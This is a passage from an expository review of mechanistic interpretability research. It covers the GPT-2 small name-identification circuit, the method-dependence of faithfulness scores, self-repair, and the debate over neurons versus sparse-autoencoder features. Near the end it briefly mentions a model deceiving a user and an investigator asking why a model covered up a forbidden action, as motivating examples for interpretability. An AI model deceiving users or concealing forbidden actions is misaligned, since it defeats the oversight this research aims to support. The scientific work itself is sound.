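Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They compared the full model's average logit difference, *F*(*M*), with the circuit's when every head outside it is ablated, *F*(*C*). The circuit is **faithful** if the two values are close. The values differed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

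A faithful circuit can still omit a second pathway that does the same job. The test of **completeness** therefore removes the same set of heads, *K*, from both the circuit and the model, and measures

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

The circuit's score and the model's score should differ little after the same set of the circuit's components, *K*, is removed from both, whatever the choice of *K*. If the circuit omits a backup, removing the main pathway will disable the circuit but not the model. There are too many sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole types of head, and sets found by a search algorithm designed to make the difference large. The first two methods found only small differences. The search found a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's score.

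The third test, **minimality**, checks whether each head contributes. A head may seem useless only because another does the same job, so Wang and colleagues could remove other heads first. They found a suitable choice of these for every head, and removing the head then changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original logit difference.

The circuit therefore did well on faithfulness, passed a lenient test of minimality and failed the hardest test of completeness. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful, so faithfulness alone could not show which circuit was better. The random sets exposed larger gaps in the smaller circuit. Shi and colleagues' stricter statistical tests later rejected the full circuit too.

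The count of 26 heads also leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues kept intact in these tests. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the model favoured the wrong name. The circuit describes how information moves between words, but not everything the model does with it.

### A score that depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit's faithfulness in several reasonable ways. Some gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Using activations from single sentences instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating heads at every word rather than only at the words the circuit specifies.

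The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing the circuit's logit differences by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which produced the lower score on their data.

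Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score varied widely from sentence to sentence, so its average was closer to the model's than its scores on individual sentences were. If an explanation is supposed to cover each sentence, researchers need to report this variation too.

Methods disagree partly because they test different claims. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages from sentences with the same grammar but three different names. These averages preserve the information that a name should come next but remove the information about which name. Setting activations to zero removes both. Using averages therefore tests how the model selects between names, while using zeros tests how it comes to produce a name at all.

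Miller and colleagues showed that the kind of ablation can determine whether a connection belongs to a circuit. They studied a compiled network that calculates what fraction of a sequence is the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. It belongs to the circuit if ablation means setting activations to zero, but not if it means replacing them with activations from another input, because that replacement changes nothing. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this network, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it by the kind of ablation each method used.

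So a faithfulness score is only meaningful together with the method that produced it. But a conclusion about the mechanism should not depend on choices unrelated to how the model predicts a name, such as whether to average before or after dividing.

### New sentences and new networks

The three-step procedure should fail if both names occur twice, as in "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, Mary told a joke. John passed the salt to". When Wang and colleagues used sentences like this to try to make the model fail, it ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when "John" replaced the second "Mary". As predicted, the model made more errors on these sentences, but the procedure doesn't explain why it still usually got them right.

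Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the isolated circuit on such sentences:

| Occurrences of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

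The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because of the ablation itself. In the original circuit, the duplicate-token heads receive information only from the second "John", because no other name occurs twice in the original sentences. Isolating the circuit therefore cuts off the second "Mary", so the heads can detect only the repetition of "John", and the circuit always suppresses "John", which is the wrong answer. In the intact model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

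Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the altered sentences. They found the same 26 heads, with ten extra connections for each additional "Mary", and these circuits kept 77% and 78% of the model's performance. The individual heads' roles therefore carried over to the altered sentences better than the three-step procedure did. They also found that the model did better when the right name came first, which could not have been predicted from the original procedure. They traced this effect to a previous-token head that attends mainly to whichever name appears first.

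Sufficiency in one network also doesn't carry over to another. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran each model on one sentence but replaced some heads' outputs at the last word with their outputs from a sentence with a different answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model then switched to the other answer more than 90% of the time. This took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five other models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random starting weights. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate.

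These small numbers are consistent with the figure of 26, because the experiment identifies only the heads that deliver the answer at the end of the sentence, not those that work it out. They do show that equally accurate models can deliver the answer differently. He and colleagues found more variation among ten training runs of Pythia-160m. Two of the runs needed only one head, and three others needed three heads.

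They also found that small samples can make a set of heads look sufficient when it isn't. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the best set succeeds 89.5% of the time. A researcher who tests every candidate set on the same 100 sentences has a 38% chance of finding one that appears to pass. With 2,000 sentences, the chance is still 16%. The problem is worst near the threshold, because the number of tests needed for a reliable answer grows with the inverse square of the distance from it, so halving the distance requires about four times as many tests.

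### When other parts compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that deliver the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%. This small drop understates how much those heads matter, because other heads had begun to raise the right name's score and one of the negative name movers had switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Researchers call this compensation **self-repair**.

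Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, so that removing the head raised the right token's score.

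Some self-repair involves no backup component. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, it divides the running list of numbers for each token by a measure of their overall magnitude. Removing a head's output often reduces that magnitude, so the model divides by a smaller number and what the other components contributed ends up larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of the self-repair they observed. Small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output account for some of the rest, because they have less to cancel when the head is removed.

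Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this second idea. They argue that compensating parts don't switch on when something breaks, but respond to the earlier component all the time. To test this, they varied the earlier component's signal gradually instead of removing it. On their scale, *λ* = 1 is the normal signal, 0 contains no information about the answer, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They propose that a later component's contribution to the right answer follows a straight line:

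contribution = *a* + *γλ*

Suppose *a* = 1 and *γ* = −3. The component normally contributes −2, so it works against the answer. When *λ* falls to 0, it contributes +1. It follows the same rule throughout, although the change in sign can look like a response to the damage. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat as *λ* fell and then jump.

In four larger models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 components tested responded significantly to the signal, and the lines predicted the effects of intermediate signals fairly well. In GPT-2 small, varying the signal in two name movers could affect ten later heads. Seven of them fitted the pattern, all with negative slopes, and the steepest slope belonged to a negative name mover. One head's response was curved, but it became straight when another negative name mover that feeds into that head was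 also controlled.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but weaker evidence for an exact straight line, because the signals used to check the line lay between those used to fit it. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that ten heads on one task can't show how general the pattern is. If their account is right, "backup" is a misleading name for a head's function, because it describes what the head does after an ablation, and the head's normal work may be to suppress the answer.

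Neuroscientists have met a related problem in zebra finches. As Hu and colleagues recount, Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs the regions downstream, which are used to its normal signals. Someone who saw only the immediate effect might conclude that the region produces the song.

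The bird's sudden loss of song made the region look more important than it was, whereas self-repair made the name movers look less important. Ablating part of a network resembles the sudden silencing, because the weights are fixed and the network can't relearn. Removing a component and then continuing to train the network would be closer to the permanent injury. Recovery would show that the network can perform the task without the component, but not that the component did nothing before.

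An experiment on mice shows how to test for redundancy directly. Before a mouse makes a movement it has learned to delay, the activity of neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicts the movement. When Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. They needed this second result to conclude that either side can maintain the movement plan and help restore the other.

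The same approach works on networks. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports removing small sets of directions from the activations of six models at two places in the sentence, the repeated name and the last word. In five of the models, removing them at only one place left scores between 0.72 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, and removing them at both places lowered the scores to 0.55 or less. In the sixth, GPT-2 small, removal at the repeated name alone was enough. In some of the other models, removing more directions at one place was also enough, so apparent redundancy can partly reflect incomplete removal.

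### Patches that open an unused route

Activation patching can mislead when researchers replace only one direction in a component's activations. The patch can activate a route that was inactive for both inputs by using a difference in their activations that doesn't normally affect the network's output. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda raised this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), and the parasite features described earlier have the same geometry.

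Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute that such patches work through dormant pathways. The question is difficult partly because whether a pathway is dormant depends on the inputs. A neuron that stays at 0 for every sentence about Mary and John might be active for other sentences, so a researcher who tested only these names could mistake a working pathway for a dormant one.

Patching the whole component as well is a useful check. In the earlier example of "the man" and "the woman", this would transfer only the subject's gender, and the verb would stay singular. If replacing all of the component's activations has much less effect than replacing one direction, the smaller patch has probably created a state that the network doesn't normally enter. Patching whole heads, as He and colleagues did, avoids this problem within each head, but it can still produce combinations of activations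 across heads that no real sentence would.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023) found that the experiments researchers use to locate facts in language models give little guidance about which layer to edit, even though knowing where a fact is located would seem to help an engineer edit it.

Suppose a model looks up a person's native language in layer 5, and layers 6 to 10 pass the answer along. An engineer could change the answer by editing layer 5, but also by making layer 8 add a strong signal for a different language, even though layer 8 never stored the fact. Conversely, an edit to the layer that stores the fact can fail if the model retrieves the fact by a second route, such as the alternative sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found.

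A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but the model may normally get the answer from somewhere else. A failed edit doesn't show that the fact is stored elsewhere. Someone who only wants to correct the model can ignore the difference between a layer that can control the answer and one that normally supplies it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know how the model recalls facts, or who needs to be sure that an edit has removed dangerous knowledge and not merely overridden it.

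### Beyond necessity and sufficiency

The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin argued in *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior* (2017) that neuroscientists had come to treat a behaviour as explained once experiments showed a circuit to be "necessary and sufficient" for it. He objected that such experiments establish only that the behaviour depends on the circuit, and don't explain how the circuit produces it.

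The circuit in GPT-2 small gives a further reason for doubt, since "necessary" and "sufficient" have no fixed meaning in these experiments. The name movers are barely necessary by the usual test, because the model loses only 5% of its score without them. The circuit is sufficient on sentences with two repeated names, but only because isolating it reveals the answer.

A stricter standard can start from Hu and colleagues' requirement that researchers predict which later quantities an intervention will change and which it will not. The failures above suggest two additions. The effect should be specific to tasks that need the operation, and the experiment needs controls for damage, compensation and the choice of method. The circuit meets some of these requirements much better than others:

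| Requirement | Evidence from the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect on the next step | Reversing the S-inhibition heads' information moves the name movers' attention to the wrong name | Met |
| Predict what will not change | Altering the name but not its position in the duplicate-token and induction heads has little effect | Met for these heads |
| Show that the effect is specific | Wang and colleagues scored their ablations only on the names task | Not shown |
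| Vary the method | Faithfulness ranges from below 0% to above 100% | Not met |
| Test for compensation | Joint ablations reveal a difference of up to 3.09 between circuit and model | Tested, and failed |
| Predict results on new inputs | The heads keep most of their roles, but the three-step procedure doesn't explain the model's success | Partly met |

The experiment in the second row tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position of the first "John". If they do, changing that position in their output should have nearly the same effect as changing it in the S-inhibition heads. It had at least 88% of that effect, while changing the name and keeping the position had less than 8%. A general disturbance would not produce this pattern, so the result supports a specific role for these heads, whatever the circuit's overall score.

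Specificity is harder to judge, because a head's function may be broader than the task in which researchers found it. On repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and backup heads also raise the score of the correct next token. "Name mover" may therefore be too narrow a description of a head that copies many kinds of token. An effect on other tasks would count against the claim that the head only copies names, but not against the claim that it copies tokens in general.

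Neuropsychologists test specificity by looking for a **double dissociation**, in which damage to one part impairs one task but spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. For GPT-2 small, researchers could remove the name movers together with the heads that compensate for them, then test the model on tasks that require copying and tasks that don't, such as subject-verb agreement. They could then remove a circuit for agreement and check whether the model still chooses the right name. If both ablations harmed both tasks equally, the heads might be ones that most computations pass through.

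Even a clean double dissociation would leave parts of the mechanism unexplained. Wang and colleagues say they did not establish how the induction heads produce information about position, a different role from the one first found for such heads. They also did not fully check how the duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens. Ablation has shown that these heads matter and patching has shown what information they pass on, but explaining how they compute it would require tracing the computation through their weights.

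## Which units an explanation should name

Before researchers can intervene on part of a network, they must decide what counts as a part. The account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names is about attention heads, while the account of agreement in Pythia-1b is mostly about neurons. Other researchers prefer autoencoder features, patterns of activity across a population of neurons, or more abstract units. The choice affects what an experiment can show. If a neuron contributes to two unrelated computations, ablating it disturbs both, and an account that assigns it only one function will be wrong.

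### From single cells to populations

Neuroscientists first took the single cell as their unit of explanation. In the 1960s, Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain has "gnostic" cells, each of which stands for a familiar object or person. Horace Barlow argued in 1972 that perception depends on a small number of active neurons that each signal something specific. Recordings from monkeys seemed to support these ideas, because some cells in the temporal lobe responded far more to faces than to other things.

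Later experiments found information that no single cell carried. In 1986, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues reported that a cell in a monkey's motor cortex fires most for one direction of arm movement but also responds to many others. One cell's firing rate therefore leaves the direction uncertain. The population settles it if each cell votes for its preferred direction:

**P** = Σᵢ *r*ᵢ**c**ᵢ

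Here **c**ᵢ is the direction that cell *i* prefers and *r*ᵢ is how much its firing rate has changed from its average. The sum, **P**, points close to the direction the arm moves.

Even face cells fit this picture. Chang and Tsao found in 2017 that each cell's response depends on where a face lies along one axis of variation, so very different faces can produce the same response. From the responses of about 200 cells, they could reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at.

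Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex while monkeys remembered which pictures they had seen and in what order. As Hu and colleagues recount, information about the task was still readable from the population after the individually selective neurons were left out. Many of the other neurons responded to combinations, such as a certain picture during a certain task. These mixed responses look confusing one at a time, but they make some decisions easier. Suppose that *a* is 1 during one task, *b* is 1 after one picture, and the monkey should respond only if exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* gives the right answer in all four cases. With a third neuron that fires only when both are 1, a weighted sum is enough:

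response = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*

Rigotti and colleagues found that the activity had less of this variety when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the monkeys relied on it.

Other neuroscientists study how a population's activity changes over time. They treat a path through the space of possible activity patterns as the unit of explanation, and ask how that path makes information available to downstream neurons.

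Research on artificial networks followed a similar course. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, compared "cat neurons", which respond mainly to one kind of image, with neurons whose activity made no obvious sense. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

(*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

where *μ*max is its average activation for its favourite class of image and *μ*rest is its average for all the others. When they deleted neurons from the network, the selective ones proved no more important than the confusing ones.

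This is a reason not to study only the neurons that are easy to label, but it does not show that neurons are the wrong unit. A neuron that computes *ab* has one definite function, although it would score poorly on a test of selectivity for *a* or *b*. Hu and colleagues also cite research by David Bau and others that found interpretable neurons whose manipulation did change a network's behaviour.

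### Superposition

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron **polysemantic** if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was **superposition**, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles to each other.

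Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The five directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. To read feature *i* from the activations **x**, a later layer can measure how far **x** extends along **v**ᵢ:

**v**ᵢ · **x** = *f*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *f*ⱼ(**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ)

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference from the others. In the pentagon, the readings come out as follows:

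| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only one feature is present, ignoring every reading of 0.31 or less gives the right answer. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is absent. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent most of the time, which is plausible for text, since few sentences are about any given topic. Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Astral Codex Ten describes a toy model with 400 features and 30 neurons.

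Each of the two neurons in the pentagon would respond to several unrelated concepts, so neither could be labelled with a single concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" and trained a sparse autoencoder to find better units. If, as the theory holds, a few features out of a large set produce each activation, an algorithm that looks for a few active directions at a time might recover them.

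A neuron in superposition differs from the mixed neurons that Rigotti and colleagues studied. The neuron that computes *ab* responds to a combination because the combination is useful. In superposition, two concepts share a neuron only because sharing saves space, and the network could have paired either one with a different concept.

### Do autoencoders find the same features twice?

If the features are the network's own parts, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. About 30% of the features matched between runs. Some kinds of autoencoder were more stable, but Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a practical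 way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

The results also depend on how many features the researcher allows. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed, while others were finer versions of features it already had. They also trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another, and it broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A small autoencoder's set of features can thus be incomplete, and the features in a large one may not be the simplest parts.

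Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others in which individual features varied between autoencoders but the subspaces they occupied recurred. Two autoencoders might describe the same plane of activations using different pairs of axes. No feature from one run would then match a feature from the other, even though both had found something real. The stable unit would be the plane, which is closer to a population code than to a list of features. A researcher who reports the plane still has to explain what the network does with positions in it.

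Autoencoders also leave something out, and Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that the usual way of reporting this loss obscures how large it is. Each further reduction in a language model's prediction error takes much more computation than the last, so a small increase in error can undo much of the training. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth of the computation, and sometimes less than a hundredth. Autoencoders have improved since then, but converting the added error into an equivalent loss of training computation is still a sensible way to judge what a set of units misses.

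### A computation traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) makes the most ambitious use of learned features, explaining how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles particular prompts. Anthropic first built a **replacement model** by training a network called a transcoder to replace Haiku's MLP layers. The transcoder has 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. In Anthropic's version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer.

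The replacement model makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected it separately for each prompt. They added an error term wherever its activations differed from Haiku's, and they kept Haiku's attention patterns fixed. The corrected model gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt. Fixing the attention patterns also makes the effect of one feature on another a simple product:

input to feature *t* = Σₛ *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ + contributions from the prompt's tokens and the errors

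Here *a*ₛ is the activation of an earlier feature *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of its connection to *t*. An **attribution graph** shows the active features as points and these products as arrows. The researchers remove the weak arrows and group similar features by hand.

One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Haiku answers "Austin". The graph shows roughly these steps:

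1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals.
3. These and the "Texas" features together activate features that promote "Austin".

A weaker path goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association.

The researchers then tested the graph on Haiku itself. They suppressed the "Texas" features and added the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". We would not expect this if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The experiment tests more than whether the features matter, because the graph predicts which new answer each replacement should produce.

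Anthropic says the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. The published cases are the successes, and even their graphs capture only a fraction of the computation, with error terms standing for whatever the features miss. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the attention heads moved it there. A person needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

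The choice of units adds another risk, because the transcoder is trained to match the MLP layers' outputs and could sometimes do this by steps that Haiku does not take. The Oakland experiment makes this unlikely for the step through "Texas", but doesn't rule it out for the many features that nobody tested.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the task in an open model without training any features. They found that small sets of ordinary MLP neurons handle steps such as getting from a city to its state, and that changing these neurons' activity changes the answer. So the explanation that the model reasons through the state does not depend on describing the network with a transcoder.

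Arora and colleagues also report that a computation can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with an autoencoder's features, and that roughly 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of a smaller model's performance on agreement. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but part of the apparent advantage of features may have come from a poor method of choosing neurons.

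### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had abandoned neurons as units of explanation because of a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped Olah find the best-known examples of superposition. In one of them, a signal for cars appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover. When Cammarata reexamined the circuit, he found nothing in the later layers that read that combination of neurons.

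The neuron for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. If so, the neuron should also respond to that shape in pictures of other things, which superposition doesn't predict.

Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layer on the network's architecture. Almost none of them were easy to interpret originally, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same. Smaller versions of the network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds, but the smaller versions did not combine unrelated things in one neuron.

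This resembles the way autoencoder features split in larger dictionaries, so splitting may be due more to the subject than to the method. Cars, for example, can be divided into coarse or fine categories. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, whereas a network's size is a fact about the network.

Cammarata also estimates how many jobs neurons have in Qwen3-32B, a language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model.

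The new figure comes from the essay's "preliminary audits", and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor considers. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Another began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If any chain of associations could count as one job, almost every neuron would qualify as having one. Cammarata has better evidence than a chain of associations for the "iy" neuron, because anyone can watch its responses develop during training, but an auditor who sees only the finished network has to rely on judgement.

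Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is easier to test. It lists three results that would have shown neurons to be the wrong unit and checks for each in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

| What would count against neurons | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons rarely have a role that anyone can identify | Removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers | The model's prediction error rose by 2.9% |
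| A neuron responds strongly to many things that no short description covers | Grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other components caused and used them | Most neurons had one role or one dominant role |
| Descriptions are too vague to predict a neuron's activity | Gave a language model only the description | It recognised passages that activate the neuron with 95% accuracy and could write text that activated it more than any in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

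The 95% is less impressive than it looks because the other passages were random text. A description that mentioned only ships would probably distinguish passages about the *Titanic* from random ones, but it would be wrong about the neuron. A harder test used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, then replaced the real activations with the predictions. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the ablation damage that such a replacement could undo. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are still genuinely polysemantic.

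Their figures for sparsity came from one mixture-of-experts model, an unusual type that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in error at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models, though by much less.

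inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, once the count includes a block that processes every token. A better way of choosing which neurons to keep would lower this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, some of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the way the model sorts tokens before they reach the experts.

Nobody can follow 286,000 labelled neurons for each word, so an explanation of the whole computation would need a way to summarise them. Neurons could still be the right unit for explaining a single behaviour, since a circuit for agreement may need only a hundred of them or fewer.

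### What a neuron adds

A neuron can look polysemantic based on what activates it and still have a consistent effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a question about a password-cracking program and a question about the Bible. The answers are John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

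An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, so Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, could study what that list contributes to the model's output. They used the J-lens, which translates activations into the words a model is ready to use. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that recalling a fact usually takes many neurons that represent related concepts.

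The "John" neuron shows that the right description depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how the model produces a name can treat the neuron as one unit with one function. But the neuron is a poor unit for storing a fact about the Bible, because editing it could also change the answer about the program. The 1% figure is also no more reliable than the lens, which works best for concepts that have words.

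Neurons can be clean even if there is superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token, but not among the neurons. In Pythia-1b, that list has 2,048 numbers, and about 131,000 neurons add to it, so the neurons' outputs can't all be at right angles to one another. Linsefors argues that superposition among the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. If this is right, neurons are suitable units for explaining what an MLP layer computes, and directions may be suitable for explaining what passes between layers.

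Critics of the return to neurons mostly dispute how much it achieves. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

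testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, sets Goodfire's findings against the field's original aims, which included explaining unexpected behaviour and predicting problems before they appear. Labels alone do neither. A label such as "promotes John" is like an entry in a parts list, and a complex behaviour such as deceiving a user would depend on thousands of parts and on the order in which they act. The same complaint applies to labelled features. Neurons do avoid one difficulty, because the researcher doesn't have to ask whether a second, trained model has misrepresented the first.

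### Units above the neuron and the feature

The units could also be larger. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens to look for concepts that a model can report and use flexibly in its reasoning. They argue that these concepts form a privileged set above a much larger amount of automatic processing, and compare them to the mental activity that people can put into words.

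Such units would suit some questions better than neurons. An investigator who asks why a model covered up a forbidden action may need to know whether the model represented the action as forbidden, but not which neurons represented it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from breaking models down completely into components, partly to study the models' thinking at different levels of abstraction. This change reflects which questions now seem urgent and isn't evidence that the smaller units were wrong.

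Abstract units, unlike neurons, need evidence that they exist. A "concept in the workspace" exists only if the activations that the lens picks out behave as one thing. Researchers can test this by changing the concept and checking whether the model's report, reasoning and later choices all change to match.

### How to tell that a choice of units is wrong

A good choice of units should let researchers predict results that a worse choice would get wrong. Sensible descriptions of the units aren't enough, since autoencoders produce describable features even from random networks. The swap from Texas to California was a better test because the units determined a specific new answer. If a researcher has to treat a unit differently in every context to keep the predictions right, it probably combines several units or is a fragment of a larger one.

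The units should also be stable, which can mean two things. First, the method should give the same units when someone repeats it on the same network. Many autoencoder features fail this test. Neurons pass automatically, but so would the neurons of a random network, so passing is not evidence that they are useful units. Second, separately trained networks should share the units. This matters only for claims about more than one network, and neurons have difficulty passing this test because training can put the same computation in different places. Recurring subspaces or a shared algorithm might pass where both neurons and single features fail.

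Finally, the units should leave little unexplained. The full set of neurons captures everything an MLP layer does, but discarding the weak activations leaves a remainder, as an autoencoder does. A 2.9% rise in prediction error may be small or large, depending on how much training it undoes, and the average may obscure a few inputs for which the discarded part was essential. The remainder should therefore be small for the behaviour being explained, including its unusual cases.

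Researchers could compare three accounts of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, one naming neurons, another an autoencoder's features, and a third a subspace for grammatical number. Each account would have the same length limit and would have to predict the effects of interventions that nobody had used to build it, including interventions on sentences with an added adverb, where the published circuit failed. If the neuron account needed a growing list of exceptions and the subspace account did not, researchers would have good reason to stop explaining agreement neuron by neuron. The result might differ for another behaviour in the same model.
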